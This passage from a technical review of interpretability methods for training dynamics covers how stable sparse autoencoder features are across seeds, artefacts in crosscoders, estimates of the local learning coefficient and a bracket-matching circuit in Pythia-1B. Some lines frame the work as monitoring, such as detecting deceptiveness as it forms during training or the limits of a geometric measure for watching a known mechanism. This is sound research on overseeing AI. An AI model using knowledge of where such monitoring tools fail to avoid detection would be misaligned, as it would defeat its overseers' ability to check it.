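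The studies also differ over what happens to the earliest features. Many of Xu and colleagues' token-level features last to the end, and about a third of Stecher and colleagues' eventual carriers were already weakly active at step 0, but Ge and colleagues' initialisation features decline. A token-level feature could both last and decline if it keeps firing but makes up a smaller share of the activations. The choice of checkpoints could also contribute to the difference. In Pythia-1B's output weights, *Learning to Read Out* classed 24 per cent of features as decaying early, but only 0.02 per cent when the dictionary left out everything before step 256. Ge and colleagues' rerun with 16 checkpoints doesn't rule out the same dependence on early checkpoints in activations, because it removed every other checkpoint across the whole run and so still covered the start.

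More closely spaced checkpoints would help show how quickly features appear. Xu and colleagues list 609 checkpoints for each of Stanford's GPT-2 models, and Ge and colleagues have studied one of these models with a crosscoder. A new crosscoder trained mostly on checkpoints from the first few thousand steps of that model's training run could show whether features appear together within a few hundred steps or one by one over several thousand.

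## How much apparent turnover comes from the measuring tool

If a researcher trains two SAEs on the same checkpoint, the model hasn't changed, so any feature that appears in only one dictionary is a false birth or a false death. Several groups have run this test, mostly to find out whether SAE features are real. The share of features they recovered ranges from under 2 per cent to about 75 per cent.

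### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. (An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token on its own.) Each SAE had 32,768 entries and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They ran Hungarian matching twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine when a feature fires. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this test, 42 per cent of features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

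Many of the unmatched features looked sensible. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who found this feature at one checkpoint but not the next would have had little reason to suspect that the SAE caused the difference.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured how often individual features come back. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and 64 active per token. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but few features were near that average. About 52 per cent of features, which the paper calls stable, reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other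 SAEs. Another 10 per cent, which it calls unstable, reappeared in at most 5 per cent. More training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make the dictionaries agree by penalizing the SAE's squared weights. They trained SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three random seeds and used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. The shared portion of live features rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, but the penalty also killed about 90 per cent of the dictionary. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 features stayed live. Thirty-five per cent of those is about 600 features, compared with about 330 for 2 per cent of the full dictionary, so the number of reproducible features grew much less than the percentage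 suggests. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 entries would learn similar features, but did not test this.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) also trained SAEs with three seeds on the same layer of the same model. They counted a feature as stable if both other SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. After a billion tokens, 64 per cent of features were stable when 64 features could fire on each token, 56 per cent when 128 could, and 3 per cent when 256 could.

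| Study | Model | Dictionary size | Directions compared (cut-off 0.7) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% on average |
| Jedryszek and Crook, no weight penalty | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder | under 2% |
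| Jedryszek and Crook, weight penalty | Pythia-70M | 16,384, about 1,700 live | Encoder and decoder | about 35% of live features |
| Lim and colleagues, 64 active | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder | 64% |

The two Pythia-70M studies' results differ by a factor of more than 30. The stricter rule explains part of this, but even by decoder direction alone, fewer than 10 per cent of Jedryszek and Crook's unpenalised features had a partner. Their dictionaries were also twice as large, and the length of training may have differed. Training length clearly matters. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with 64 active features, stable features made up only 15 per cent of the stable and unstable features combined after 50 million tokens, but about 75 per cent after a billion. A researcher therefore can't take a baseline from another paper, even one about the same layer of the same model.

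An SAE can reconstruct activations well even if its features would change with more training data, so a baseline is still needed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well, but only 2 per cent of their features strictly matched the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Stecher and colleagues trained their SAEs on only about 250,000 tokens, so those SAEs had probably not settled.

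### What happens to the features that don't match

When a feature found by one SAE has no match in another, the second SAE may have missed it entirely, or it may have described the same part of the activation space with different directions. For example, suppose that part of a model's activations spread evenly in all directions over a plane. One SAE covers the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300. Both do equally well. The closest directions from the two SAEs have a cosine of 0.5, so at a cut-off of 0.7 all three features would seem to have disappeared and been replaced by three new ones.

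*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that in GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted for most of the unstable features in other SAEs. In a synthetic test with 100 known features, the 80 that pointed in generic directions came back almost every time, while the 20 that shared a single plane did so about a quarter of the time.

Comparing the space that a group of features spans could reveal persistence that one-to-one matching misses. But the unstable features in GPT-2 spanned roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, by effective rank. This is so much of the layer that the persistence of the space would be weak evidence that a particular concept had persisted.

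Features that do match can still behave differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li deleted a feature found by one SAE, separately deleted its match in another, and compared the changes in the model's output:

error = ‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A pair would just pass if the second change had the same direction as the first but half the size. In three settings, 12, 41 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed. None did when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, so passing by luck is very unlikely. Even among pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7, 11 to 41 per cent failed. So, at least in these models, a direction match is weaker evidence that a feature persists than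 it appears.

### How errors build up over a chain

Most studies of training follow features through several checkpoints, and errors accumulate along the way. Suppose 70 per cent of features match between two dictionaries of the same checkpoint. If each comparison is an independent draw, the share that survives six comparisons is

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

A researcher would report that 88 per cent of features had died during training, although nothing had changed.

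This is probably too pessimistic, because some features are much easier to find than others. At the other extreme, if 70 per cent of features matched every time and 30 per cent never did, 70 per cent would survive the whole chain. The GPT-2 results fall between these extremes. Their average match rate of 75 per cent would leave 18 per cent of features after six independent comparisons. But 52 per cent of the features came back almost every time, so between 40 and 55 per cent would probably survive.

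Other studies show the same departure from independence. In Li's most reproducible setting, 70 per cent of pairs passed. If passes were independent, 24 per cent of features would have passed in all four other SAEs, but 57 per cent did. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one of them. If each feature had an independent 58 per cent chance of going unmatched in each of the other eight, the figure would have been about 1 per cent.

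A same-checkpoint control gives a way to correct for these errors. Suppose the dictionary for a later checkpoint finds 70 per cent of the features it could find, and 63 per cent of the earlier checkpoint's features have a match in it. Then

share that really survived ≈ 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90

Unmatched features make up 37 per cent of the earlier dictionary. Of those 37 percentage points, 10 are features that really disappeared, and 27 are surviving features that the later SAE missed. Over six such comparisons, if the comparisons were independent, estimated survival would be 6 per cent without correcting for missed features and 53 per cent with the correction.

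A researcher can avoid assuming independence by training seven SAEs with different seeds on one checkpoint and analysing them as if they came from seven checkpoints. If 45 per cent of features survive this placebo chain and 30 per cent survive the real one, about two-thirds (30/45) really lasted. This calculation still assumes that hard-to-find features are as likely to survive training as the rest. It also gives only an overall proportion, so it can't show whether a particular feature disappeared.

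Lim and colleagues identify unreliable features with less compute by predicting stability from six statistics of a single SAE, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Matched pairs tended to fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, which suggests that crowded features were not simply matching neighbours of their true counterparts. Firing frequency predicted stability much less well, with an AUC of 0.61. The six-statistic predictor's AUC fell to 0.70 when the researchers fitted it to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens and applied it to SAEs trained on a billion. They did not test whether a predictor fitted at one checkpoint of the model works at another.

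### Splitting and absorption

Splitting and absorption can both look like turnover because they move information between dictionary entries. In splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one, often in a larger dictionary. In absorption, a specific feature stops a general one from firing.

Suppose a "starts with S" feature fires on 100 tokens of a test text. In the next checkpoint's dictionary, new features for "short" and "school" fire on 60 of those tokens, and the broad feature fires only on the other 40. If a feature must keep at least half of its tokens to count as surviving, the broad feature counts as dead, and the two narrow ones may count as births. Together, the three features still fire on the original 100 tokens, which suggests that the information has only moved to other dictionary entries.

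Li tested for splitting by replacing each deleted feature with a sum of up to eight features from the other SAE. This hardly changed the number of pairs that passed, which was 304, 1,058 and 1,795 out of 2,560 in the three settings, compared with 304, 1,057 and 1,790 for single matches. A weighted sum of all the other SAE's features added only 41 to 62 passes in each setting. Splitting therefore explains few of the mismatches in these vision models. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, because longer training increases absorption but makes dictionaries agree more.

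Training every SAE for longer won't remove the problem. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the 500-million-token reference. If a researcher trains the SAEs for different lengths of time, absorption may differ between checkpoints for that reason alone.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

The standard way to label features automatically is to have a language model describe the text on which a feature fires, then test whether the description predicts where else it fires. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also yield plausible descriptions.

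Retraining the SAE with new seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones much better than description scores do. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that most features were unstable across seeds, even though many had high description scores. This seems at odds with the token-level features that Xu and colleagues found at step 0. One possible explanation is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these dictionaries had only 16,384 entries, so each SAE may have grouped the tokens differently.

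Low stability at step 0 also inflates the number of births. To estimate how many of a later checkpoint's features already existed, researchers need to divide the share that match the earlier checkpoint by the match rate between two dictionaries of that earlier checkpoint. If that rate is 5 per cent at step 0, 95 per cent of later features would look new even if all of them had been there from the start. Many features surely do form in the first thousand steps, but researchers can't tell how many by counting from a random network unless they also measure the match rate there.

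### False differences in crosscoders

A crosscoder removes the need to match features, but it introduces artefacts of its own. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They called a feature chat-only if its decoder norm in the base model was at most a fifth of its norm in the chat model. A crosscoder with the usual sparsity penalty had 3,176 such features, but most of them were also present in the base model and so did not originate in fine-tuning.

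The researchers identified two causes. The first is complete shrinkage, described earlier, in which the penalty reduces a weak feature's decoder norm to zero. For example, if λ is 1 and a feature fires with strength 1, a feature present in amounts of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets decoder norms of 0.5 and 0.

The second cause is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate entries for the two models. A single entry with norm 1 in both models adds strength × (1 + 1) to the penalty. Two entries that fire together at that strength, each with norm 1 in one model and 0 in the other, add the same total, so the penalty does not favor the shared entry. The researchers found such pairs, one entry chat-only and the other base-only, whose directions had a cosine of 1.

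Their test, latent scaling, measures how much of a feature each model's activations contain. It takes the feature's strengths f and its chat direction d, and finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β f d − h‖²

where h is the activation vector and the sum is over tokens. The researchers calculate β once for each model and divide the base value by the chat value. In the shrinkage example, where d has length 0.5, β is 0.8 for the base model and 2 for the chat model (assuming nothing else overlaps with the feature). The ratio is 0.4, so the base model contains 40 per cent as much of the feature, even though its decoder norm is zero.

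To find out which fault is responsible, they repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on the error, which is the part it failed to reconstruct. The cause is shrinkage if the feature shows up in the error, and decoupling if it shows up in the reconstruction, because other entries then also represent it. They count a feature as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

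Their remedy is BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text. Decoder norms no longer shrink, and representing one concept with two entries wastes one of the limited places. Among the 3,176 features with the largest norm differences, more were truly chat-specific than in the penalised crosscoder, whatever cut-offs the researchers used. Norm differences also better indicated which features affected behaviour. The researchers tested this by adding features to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. Near the start of a response, the half with the largest norm differences closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. In the penalised crosscoder, ranking features by norm difference did not identify the ones that mattered for these predictions.

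BatchTopK crosscoders may err in the opposite direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, argue that crosscoders favour shared features because a dictionary entry reduces reconstruction error more if it helps reconstruct both models. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama typically had a norm in Qwen about one eighth of their norm in Llama. In synthetic data, reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the features that were truly exclusive to one model, but also produced more false ones. In a comparison of checkpoints, a penalised crosscoder can therefore produce false births and deaths, while a BatchTopK crosscoder may miss real ones.

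Neither design settles how to treat a feature with similar norms but different directions in the two models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a standard model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. It classed many features as shared based on their norms, although the cosine between their two directions was near 0, or in a few cases near −1. Models with different architectures need not use the same axes, so a low cosine there doesn't prove that the features differ. The angle is more informative for neighbouring checkpoints because they share most of their training history. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses angles to sort shared features into those that fine-tuning preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected. But a feature classed as redirected could be one feature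 that drifted or two unrelated features that happen to share an entry.

Latent scaling can also miss a feature that is already in the base model, because it tests only for the chat model's direction. If the base model represents the same feature at a right angle to that direction, β is 0 and the feature looks new. This matters most around step 1,000 of Pythia's training, where Ge and colleagues found that feature directions turned most sharply. The test could instead use the best-fitting direction at each checkpoint, but it would then also pick up other features that tend to occur on the same tokens. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now fires on different text.

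### Retraining the model itself

All the controls so far hold the model fixed. Testing whether a feature would form at the same time in another training run requires training the model again. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released nine new runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. With the originals, there are ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints. The new runs changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

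The researchers trained probes for seven properties of language, such as parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. Across random seeds and model sizes, the probes' performance began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly, and mostly levelled off by about step 10,000. This supports Ge and colleagues' finding that features began to emerge at about the same step in reseeded copies of Pythia-160M.

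They also calculated statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size, and fitted a statistical model that divides training into five states. These are the average steps at which the runs changed state, with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Model size | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
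| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

The figures for the largest model exclude two runs in which the loss spiked and performance dropped. Even without them, the timing of the first change varied by more than its average. In the smaller models the timing repeated closely, which is partly to be expected because all the runs followed the same step-size schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues note that changes in the probes' directions roughly track that schedule. A five-state model of training will also divide a smooth trend at similar points in every run.

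Two runs with similar timing can still learn different things. By the end of training, different runs of the same model agreed only moderately on multiple-choice questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study did not train SAEs, so it can't show whether individual features repeat. *PhysSAE* (2026) varied both the network seed and the SAE seed in small networks that solve physics equations. Matched features from different SAEs of one network had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. The measured degree to which causal effects were localised, however, stayed stable across retrained networks. Broad properties of training may therefore be much more repeatable than the features found by a single SAE.

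### What a claim of birth or death needs

A study of seven checkpoints could train three SAEs on each, 21 in all, with the same size, sparsity and amount of data. It would follow only the features that all three SAEs find at the starting checkpoint, and report the rest as untrackable. Training four more SAEs on one of the checkpoints would bring its total to seven, enough for a placebo chain.

A researcher should call a feature dead only if they cannot find it in any of the three later dictionaries, whether as one entry or a combination of several, and a probe trained on the later checkpoint cannot predict the tokens on which the feature used to fire. Calling a feature new requires the same tests on earlier checkpoints, including a probe at step 0 to rule out features that random weights already provide. A researcher using a crosscoder should also add latent scaling and retrain the crosscoder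 with new seeds. A claim about when such features generally form also requires repeating the whole analysis on other training runs, and PolyPythias supplies ten for each of its model sizes.

The work is manageable for a short list of concepts in small models. For concepts such as deception, finding enough examples may be harder. If a concept comes up once in 100,000 tokens, a million-token sample contains only about ten examples, too few to tell whether the model lost the feature or the SAE missed it by chance. The test text would need many more examples than ordinary text contains.

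## Developmental interpretability and the shape of the loss landscape

Dictionaries can only find the kinds of features they are designed for, and the controls they need are hard to run for rare concepts. Developmental interpretability needs no dictionary because it starts from the weights. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed dividing training into stages using the geometry of the loss, then finding out what had formed in each stage. The name refers to developmental biology, which explains an animal's body by following its growth from an embryo.

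In the loss landscape, each setting of the weights is a point on a map, and the loss at that setting is the height of the ground. Training moves the network downhill. Developmental interpretability studies the shape of the ground around a checkpoint, especially how far the weights can move without raising the loss.

The working hypothesis of developmental interpretability is that enough of a network's structure forms in sudden reorganisations, called phase transitions, to make them worth searching for. With a tool that detected them, other researchers would know when and where to look, and ideally developers could stop a run as deceptiveness began to form. In a comment under the post, the researcher John Wentworth gave a stronger reason to focus on phase transitions. Anyone watching a run can extrapolate from what they see between transitions, but the extrapolation fails when a transition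 occurs.

Hoogland and colleagues also listed four ways the programme could fail. Most of the important structures might form gradually. Transitions might be so frequent that nobody could sort through them, or so large that each one involved most of the network. Or researchers might understand the new structures individually but be unable to combine them into an account of the whole model.

### The local learning coefficient

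The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. It deals with models, including neural networks, in which many different weight settings make the same predictions. The theory describes an idealised learner that, after seeing n examples, gives every setting of the weights a probability. The share that goes to one region of the landscape depends mainly on

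n × loss + λ ln n

where a lower total means a higher probability. Here λ is the region's local learning coefficient (LLC), which is lower when the weights have more freedom to move without changing the loss.

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A but an LLC 10 higher. After 1,000 examples, B's lower loss counts 10 in its favor and its higher LLC counts 69 against it, so A is more probable. After 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 92, so B is more probable. Probability depends exponentially on the total, so nearly all of it moves from A to B in a phase transition, within a fairly narrow range around 9,100 examples.

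Real training follows a single path of gradient steps instead of weighing every setting at once. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that most sudden changes in training are still transitions of this kind, because the same landscape shapes both processes. In a later review of the post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy listed this link among the parts missing from the theory.

To define the LLC, take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the solution's own, and let V(ε) be their volume. As ε shrinks towards zero,

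V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant (there can also be a logarithmic factor). With a single weight w, the volume is just the length of an interval. If the loss is w², it stays within ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so the interval has length 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. The table compares these with a steeper parabola and with a weight that doesn't affect the loss, for w between −1 and 1.

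| Loss | Length at ε = 0.01 | Length at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| 9w² | 0.067 | 0.0067 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The LLC depends on how fast the interval shrinks, not on its initial length, so w² and 9w² have the same LLC. In a network with d weights, λ is d/2 if the data determine every weight, and each free direction lowers it. If the loss is (u + v)², only the sum of the two weights matters, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

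### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions. Researchers estimate the LLC by shaking the weights and recording how much the loss rises:

1. Load the checkpoint and measure its loss on a sample of text.
2. Move the weights slightly. Each move combines a small step that lowers the loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and random noise.
3. Repeat many times, recording the loss at every step.
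4. Average the recorded losses and calculate

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss − loss at the checkpoint)

The factor nβ also sets how strongly sampling is weighted toward low loss. If nβ is 100 and there is no pull, the average loss in the one-weight examples is 0.005 for w² and 0.0025 for w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives the correct estimates, 0.5 and 0.25.

The pull keeps the sampler from moving to a different solution, but it also lowers the estimate. A pull of strength γ adds γw²/2 to the sampler's penalty, so the estimate for w² becomes 0.5 × 100 / (100 + γ/2). At γ = 200 this is 0.25, the same as the estimate for w⁴ without a pull. The theory also assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training.

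### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried the method on two small models. One was a language model with about 3 million weights. Its two layers contained only attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

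| Training steps | Changes they found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predictions come to match the frequencies of token pairs |
| 900 to 6,500 | The model uses token positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model uses patterns from earlier in the passage |
| 17,000 onwards | None of significance |

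Using a crosscoder, Ge and colleagues found a similar order in Pythia, with token statistics first, then features for the previous token, then induction. However, the boundaries between stages do not mark when structures begin. The heads that would later carry out induction started to exchange information in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns had measurably changed.

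The other model had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear function from examples in its input. It did this well by step 40,000. From then until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Over the same period, the LLC fell sharply and many of the weights that rescale the activations went to zero. This is good evidence that the LLC can detect a change that does not show up in average performance. Statistics based on the landscape's curvature alone did not show clear stage boundaries in this model.

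Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated training with other random seeds, so the boundaries are not accidents of one run. It is less certain that the boundaries match changes inside the network, because the team looked for those changes after drawing the boundaries, and most stretches of training contain some change. Repeating the same search with boundaries at arbitrary steps would show how much of the match is chance. The researchers present the results as two case studies and leave open whether the geometry causes the changes. They also have no full explanation for the stages in which the LLC falls, since it rises in the theory's standard transitions.

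### Coefficients for single attention heads

A single LLC estimate for a whole network can't show where in the network a change happened. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates the LLC of one attention head at a time, letting the sampler change that head's weights while all other weights stay frozen. It uses the same two-layer language model, which has eight heads per layer. Wang and colleagues warn that the true values for transformers are unknown, but they expect the estimates to rank heads correctly.

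The heads' curves started out alike and then diverged. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape produced the same groups that the researchers had made by classifying what the heads did at the end of training. In the second layer, heads with high coefficients had memorised many multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent. Heads with low coefficients followed simple rules, such as matching brackets.

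The researchers also changed the text used to measure the loss. On general text, the model's two induction heads finished with almost identical coefficients, but on computer code one head's was clearly higher, which suggested that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When the researchers deleted each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without this one tended to involve punctuation and special characters. They judged this from examples, without a formal test. This is still better evidence than the stage boundaries, because the researchers measured the coefficients first, and the measurement separated two heads that had looked the same.

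Measuring the loss on text generated by a one-layer model also pointed to a previously undescribed group of heads, spread over both layers, that work together to predict multigrams. It also showed that several heads that ended up as previous-token or induction heads had helped to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500. Because heads can change function during training, following a head is not the same as following a feature.

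### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a component would respond to a small change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, imagine adding a little legal text or code to the training mixture and ask how the average loss in the LLC estimate would shift for a given head. They don't need to retrain the model, because the draws from the original sampler are enough:

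χ = −covariance(L, ℓ − L)

Here L is the loss on the original mixture, and ℓ is the loss on the added text or on a single token. Both are measured as the sampler moves the head's weights.

Suppose three draws raise L by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If they raise the loss on the token "court" by 0, 0.2 and 0.4, χ is about −0.007. Disturbing the head makes "court" harder to predict, so the head probably helps to predict it. If the draws instead lower the loss on "court" by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, χ is about 0.013, and the head probably works against predicting it. Baker and colleagues call the first case expression and the second suppression. In practice they first subtract each head's average over all tokens.

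They calculated susceptibilities for a 3-million-weight model of the same design, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and looked for the main patterns in the results. The analysis separated induction heads from multigram heads without labels. But a single pattern accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. Most of what the method measures is therefore shared by all the heads in a layer. The differences between heads make up only a small part of the measurement, so sampling error affects them more.

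A token's susceptibility also correlated very little with how much its loss changed when the researchers deleted the head. They take this to mean that susceptibilities contain new information. It also means that deletion, the usual test of a head's causal role, does not confirm the interpretation token by token.

### A known circuit in a billion-weight model

These models are tiny by current standards. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) cite work that has applied LLC estimates and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model (a model that scores answers) with 9 billion. At that scale, researchers lacked a mechanism identified by other means that they could check the geometry against. In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun supplied one for Pythia-1B and followed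 it through all 154 checkpoints.

The task was to close nested brackets. Given "( [ ] {", the correct closing bracket is "}", since it must match the most recent bracket still open. With four types of bracket, the finished model's top prediction was correct 59.5 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually allowed at that point. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86 per cent of the time.

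Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP, which makes 144 components. By deleting and restoring them, Ji and colleagues identified 26 that carry out the task in five steps: they encode the current token, update a record of the open brackets, read off the type needed, convert it to a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. Twenty-four directions hold the record. When the researchers removed these directions from the components that write the record, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing random sets of 24 directions left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. The circuit is therefore well supported, and the evidence for it does not depend on the geometry they tested next.

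### Samplers that stray too far

Before testing the geometry, Ji and colleagues checked whether the usual sampler stays near the checkpoint. They ran it on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints. With standard settings, it typically moved each weight by about three times the weight's normal size. In all 48 runs, the model's final predictions differed noticeably from those at the checkpoint. Most of the LLC estimates were negative, even though the true coefficient can never be negative.

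With the settings from one of their own larger sweeps, the finished model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, close to the 10.8 that random guessing among Pythia's 50,304 tokens would give. Keeping the sampler close would have required a pull like the one in the one-weight example, but so much stronger that the loss would have had almost no influence on where the sampler went.

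This doesn't overturn the results on 3-million-weight models, for which the researchers tuned their samplers separately. But an LLC curve for a large model needs a check that the sampled weights still make roughly the same predictions. Ji and colleagues built that check into their method by considering only small displacements that left the predictions nearly unchanged, and they calculated the curvature of the landscape directly.

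### What the geometry tracked

They compared three measurements of each component with the effect of deleting it. Total steepness is how fast predictions change, on average, as the component's weights move in random directions. The constrained count is roughly the number of directions in which the weights can't move freely, and it is the closest of the three to the LLC. Output sensitivity is how much predictions change when one scales the component's output slightly up or down.

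The table gives the median correlation between changes in each measurement and changes in deletion effect from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The last column uses a typical component's deletion effect instead of each component's own.

| Measurement | Component's own deletion effect | Typical component's deletion effect |
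|---|---|---|
| Total steepness | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Constrained count | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Output sensitivity | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total steepness shows that something is changing across the model but gives little information about where. Output sensitivity is specific to the component, but its near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks because it measures the effect of scaling the component's output slightly, and the deletion test it predicts scales that same output to zero.

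The constrained count is also specific, but its correlation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. As a circuit component becomes more important, its effect grows mostly along directions that the data already constrain. Similarly, changing the loss from w² to 9w² leaves the LLC at 1/2. A developer using the count to monitor a known mechanism could therefore miss most of the mechanism's growth.

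Singular learning theory is meant to detect more than ordinary curvature, such as the difference between w² and w⁴. But in the region where predictions stay the same, terms beyond curvature made up only about 0.03 per cent of the LLC estimate at a typical setting. For this model and task, the estimate was therefore almost entirely a summary of curvature, which researchers had long used to measure the importance of weights.

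The straying sampler's estimates rose along with a probe's ability to read the distance back to the most recent unclosed bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, a relationship that the local measurements missed. But the changes from one checkpoint to the next were almost uncorrelated (0.02), so the estimates would not help to date the feature. Another probe could already read the nesting depth from the random starting weights, which is a further reason to check step 0 before reporting that a feature appeared during training.

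At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates from a better-controlled sampler ranked components much as deletion did, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. The study covers one model and one artificial task, though a second set of bracket strings gave similar results.

### A skill that outlives its components

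The study's clearest developmental result comes from deleting heads. Ji and colleagues followed three heads in layer 7 (counting from zero) on a version of the task with two types of bracket. They scored the model by how strongly it preferred the correct closing bracket to a wrong one. The table shows how far the score fell when they deleted each head, so a negative number means the model did better without it.

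| Head deleted | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L7H4 | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| L7H5 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| L7H2 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

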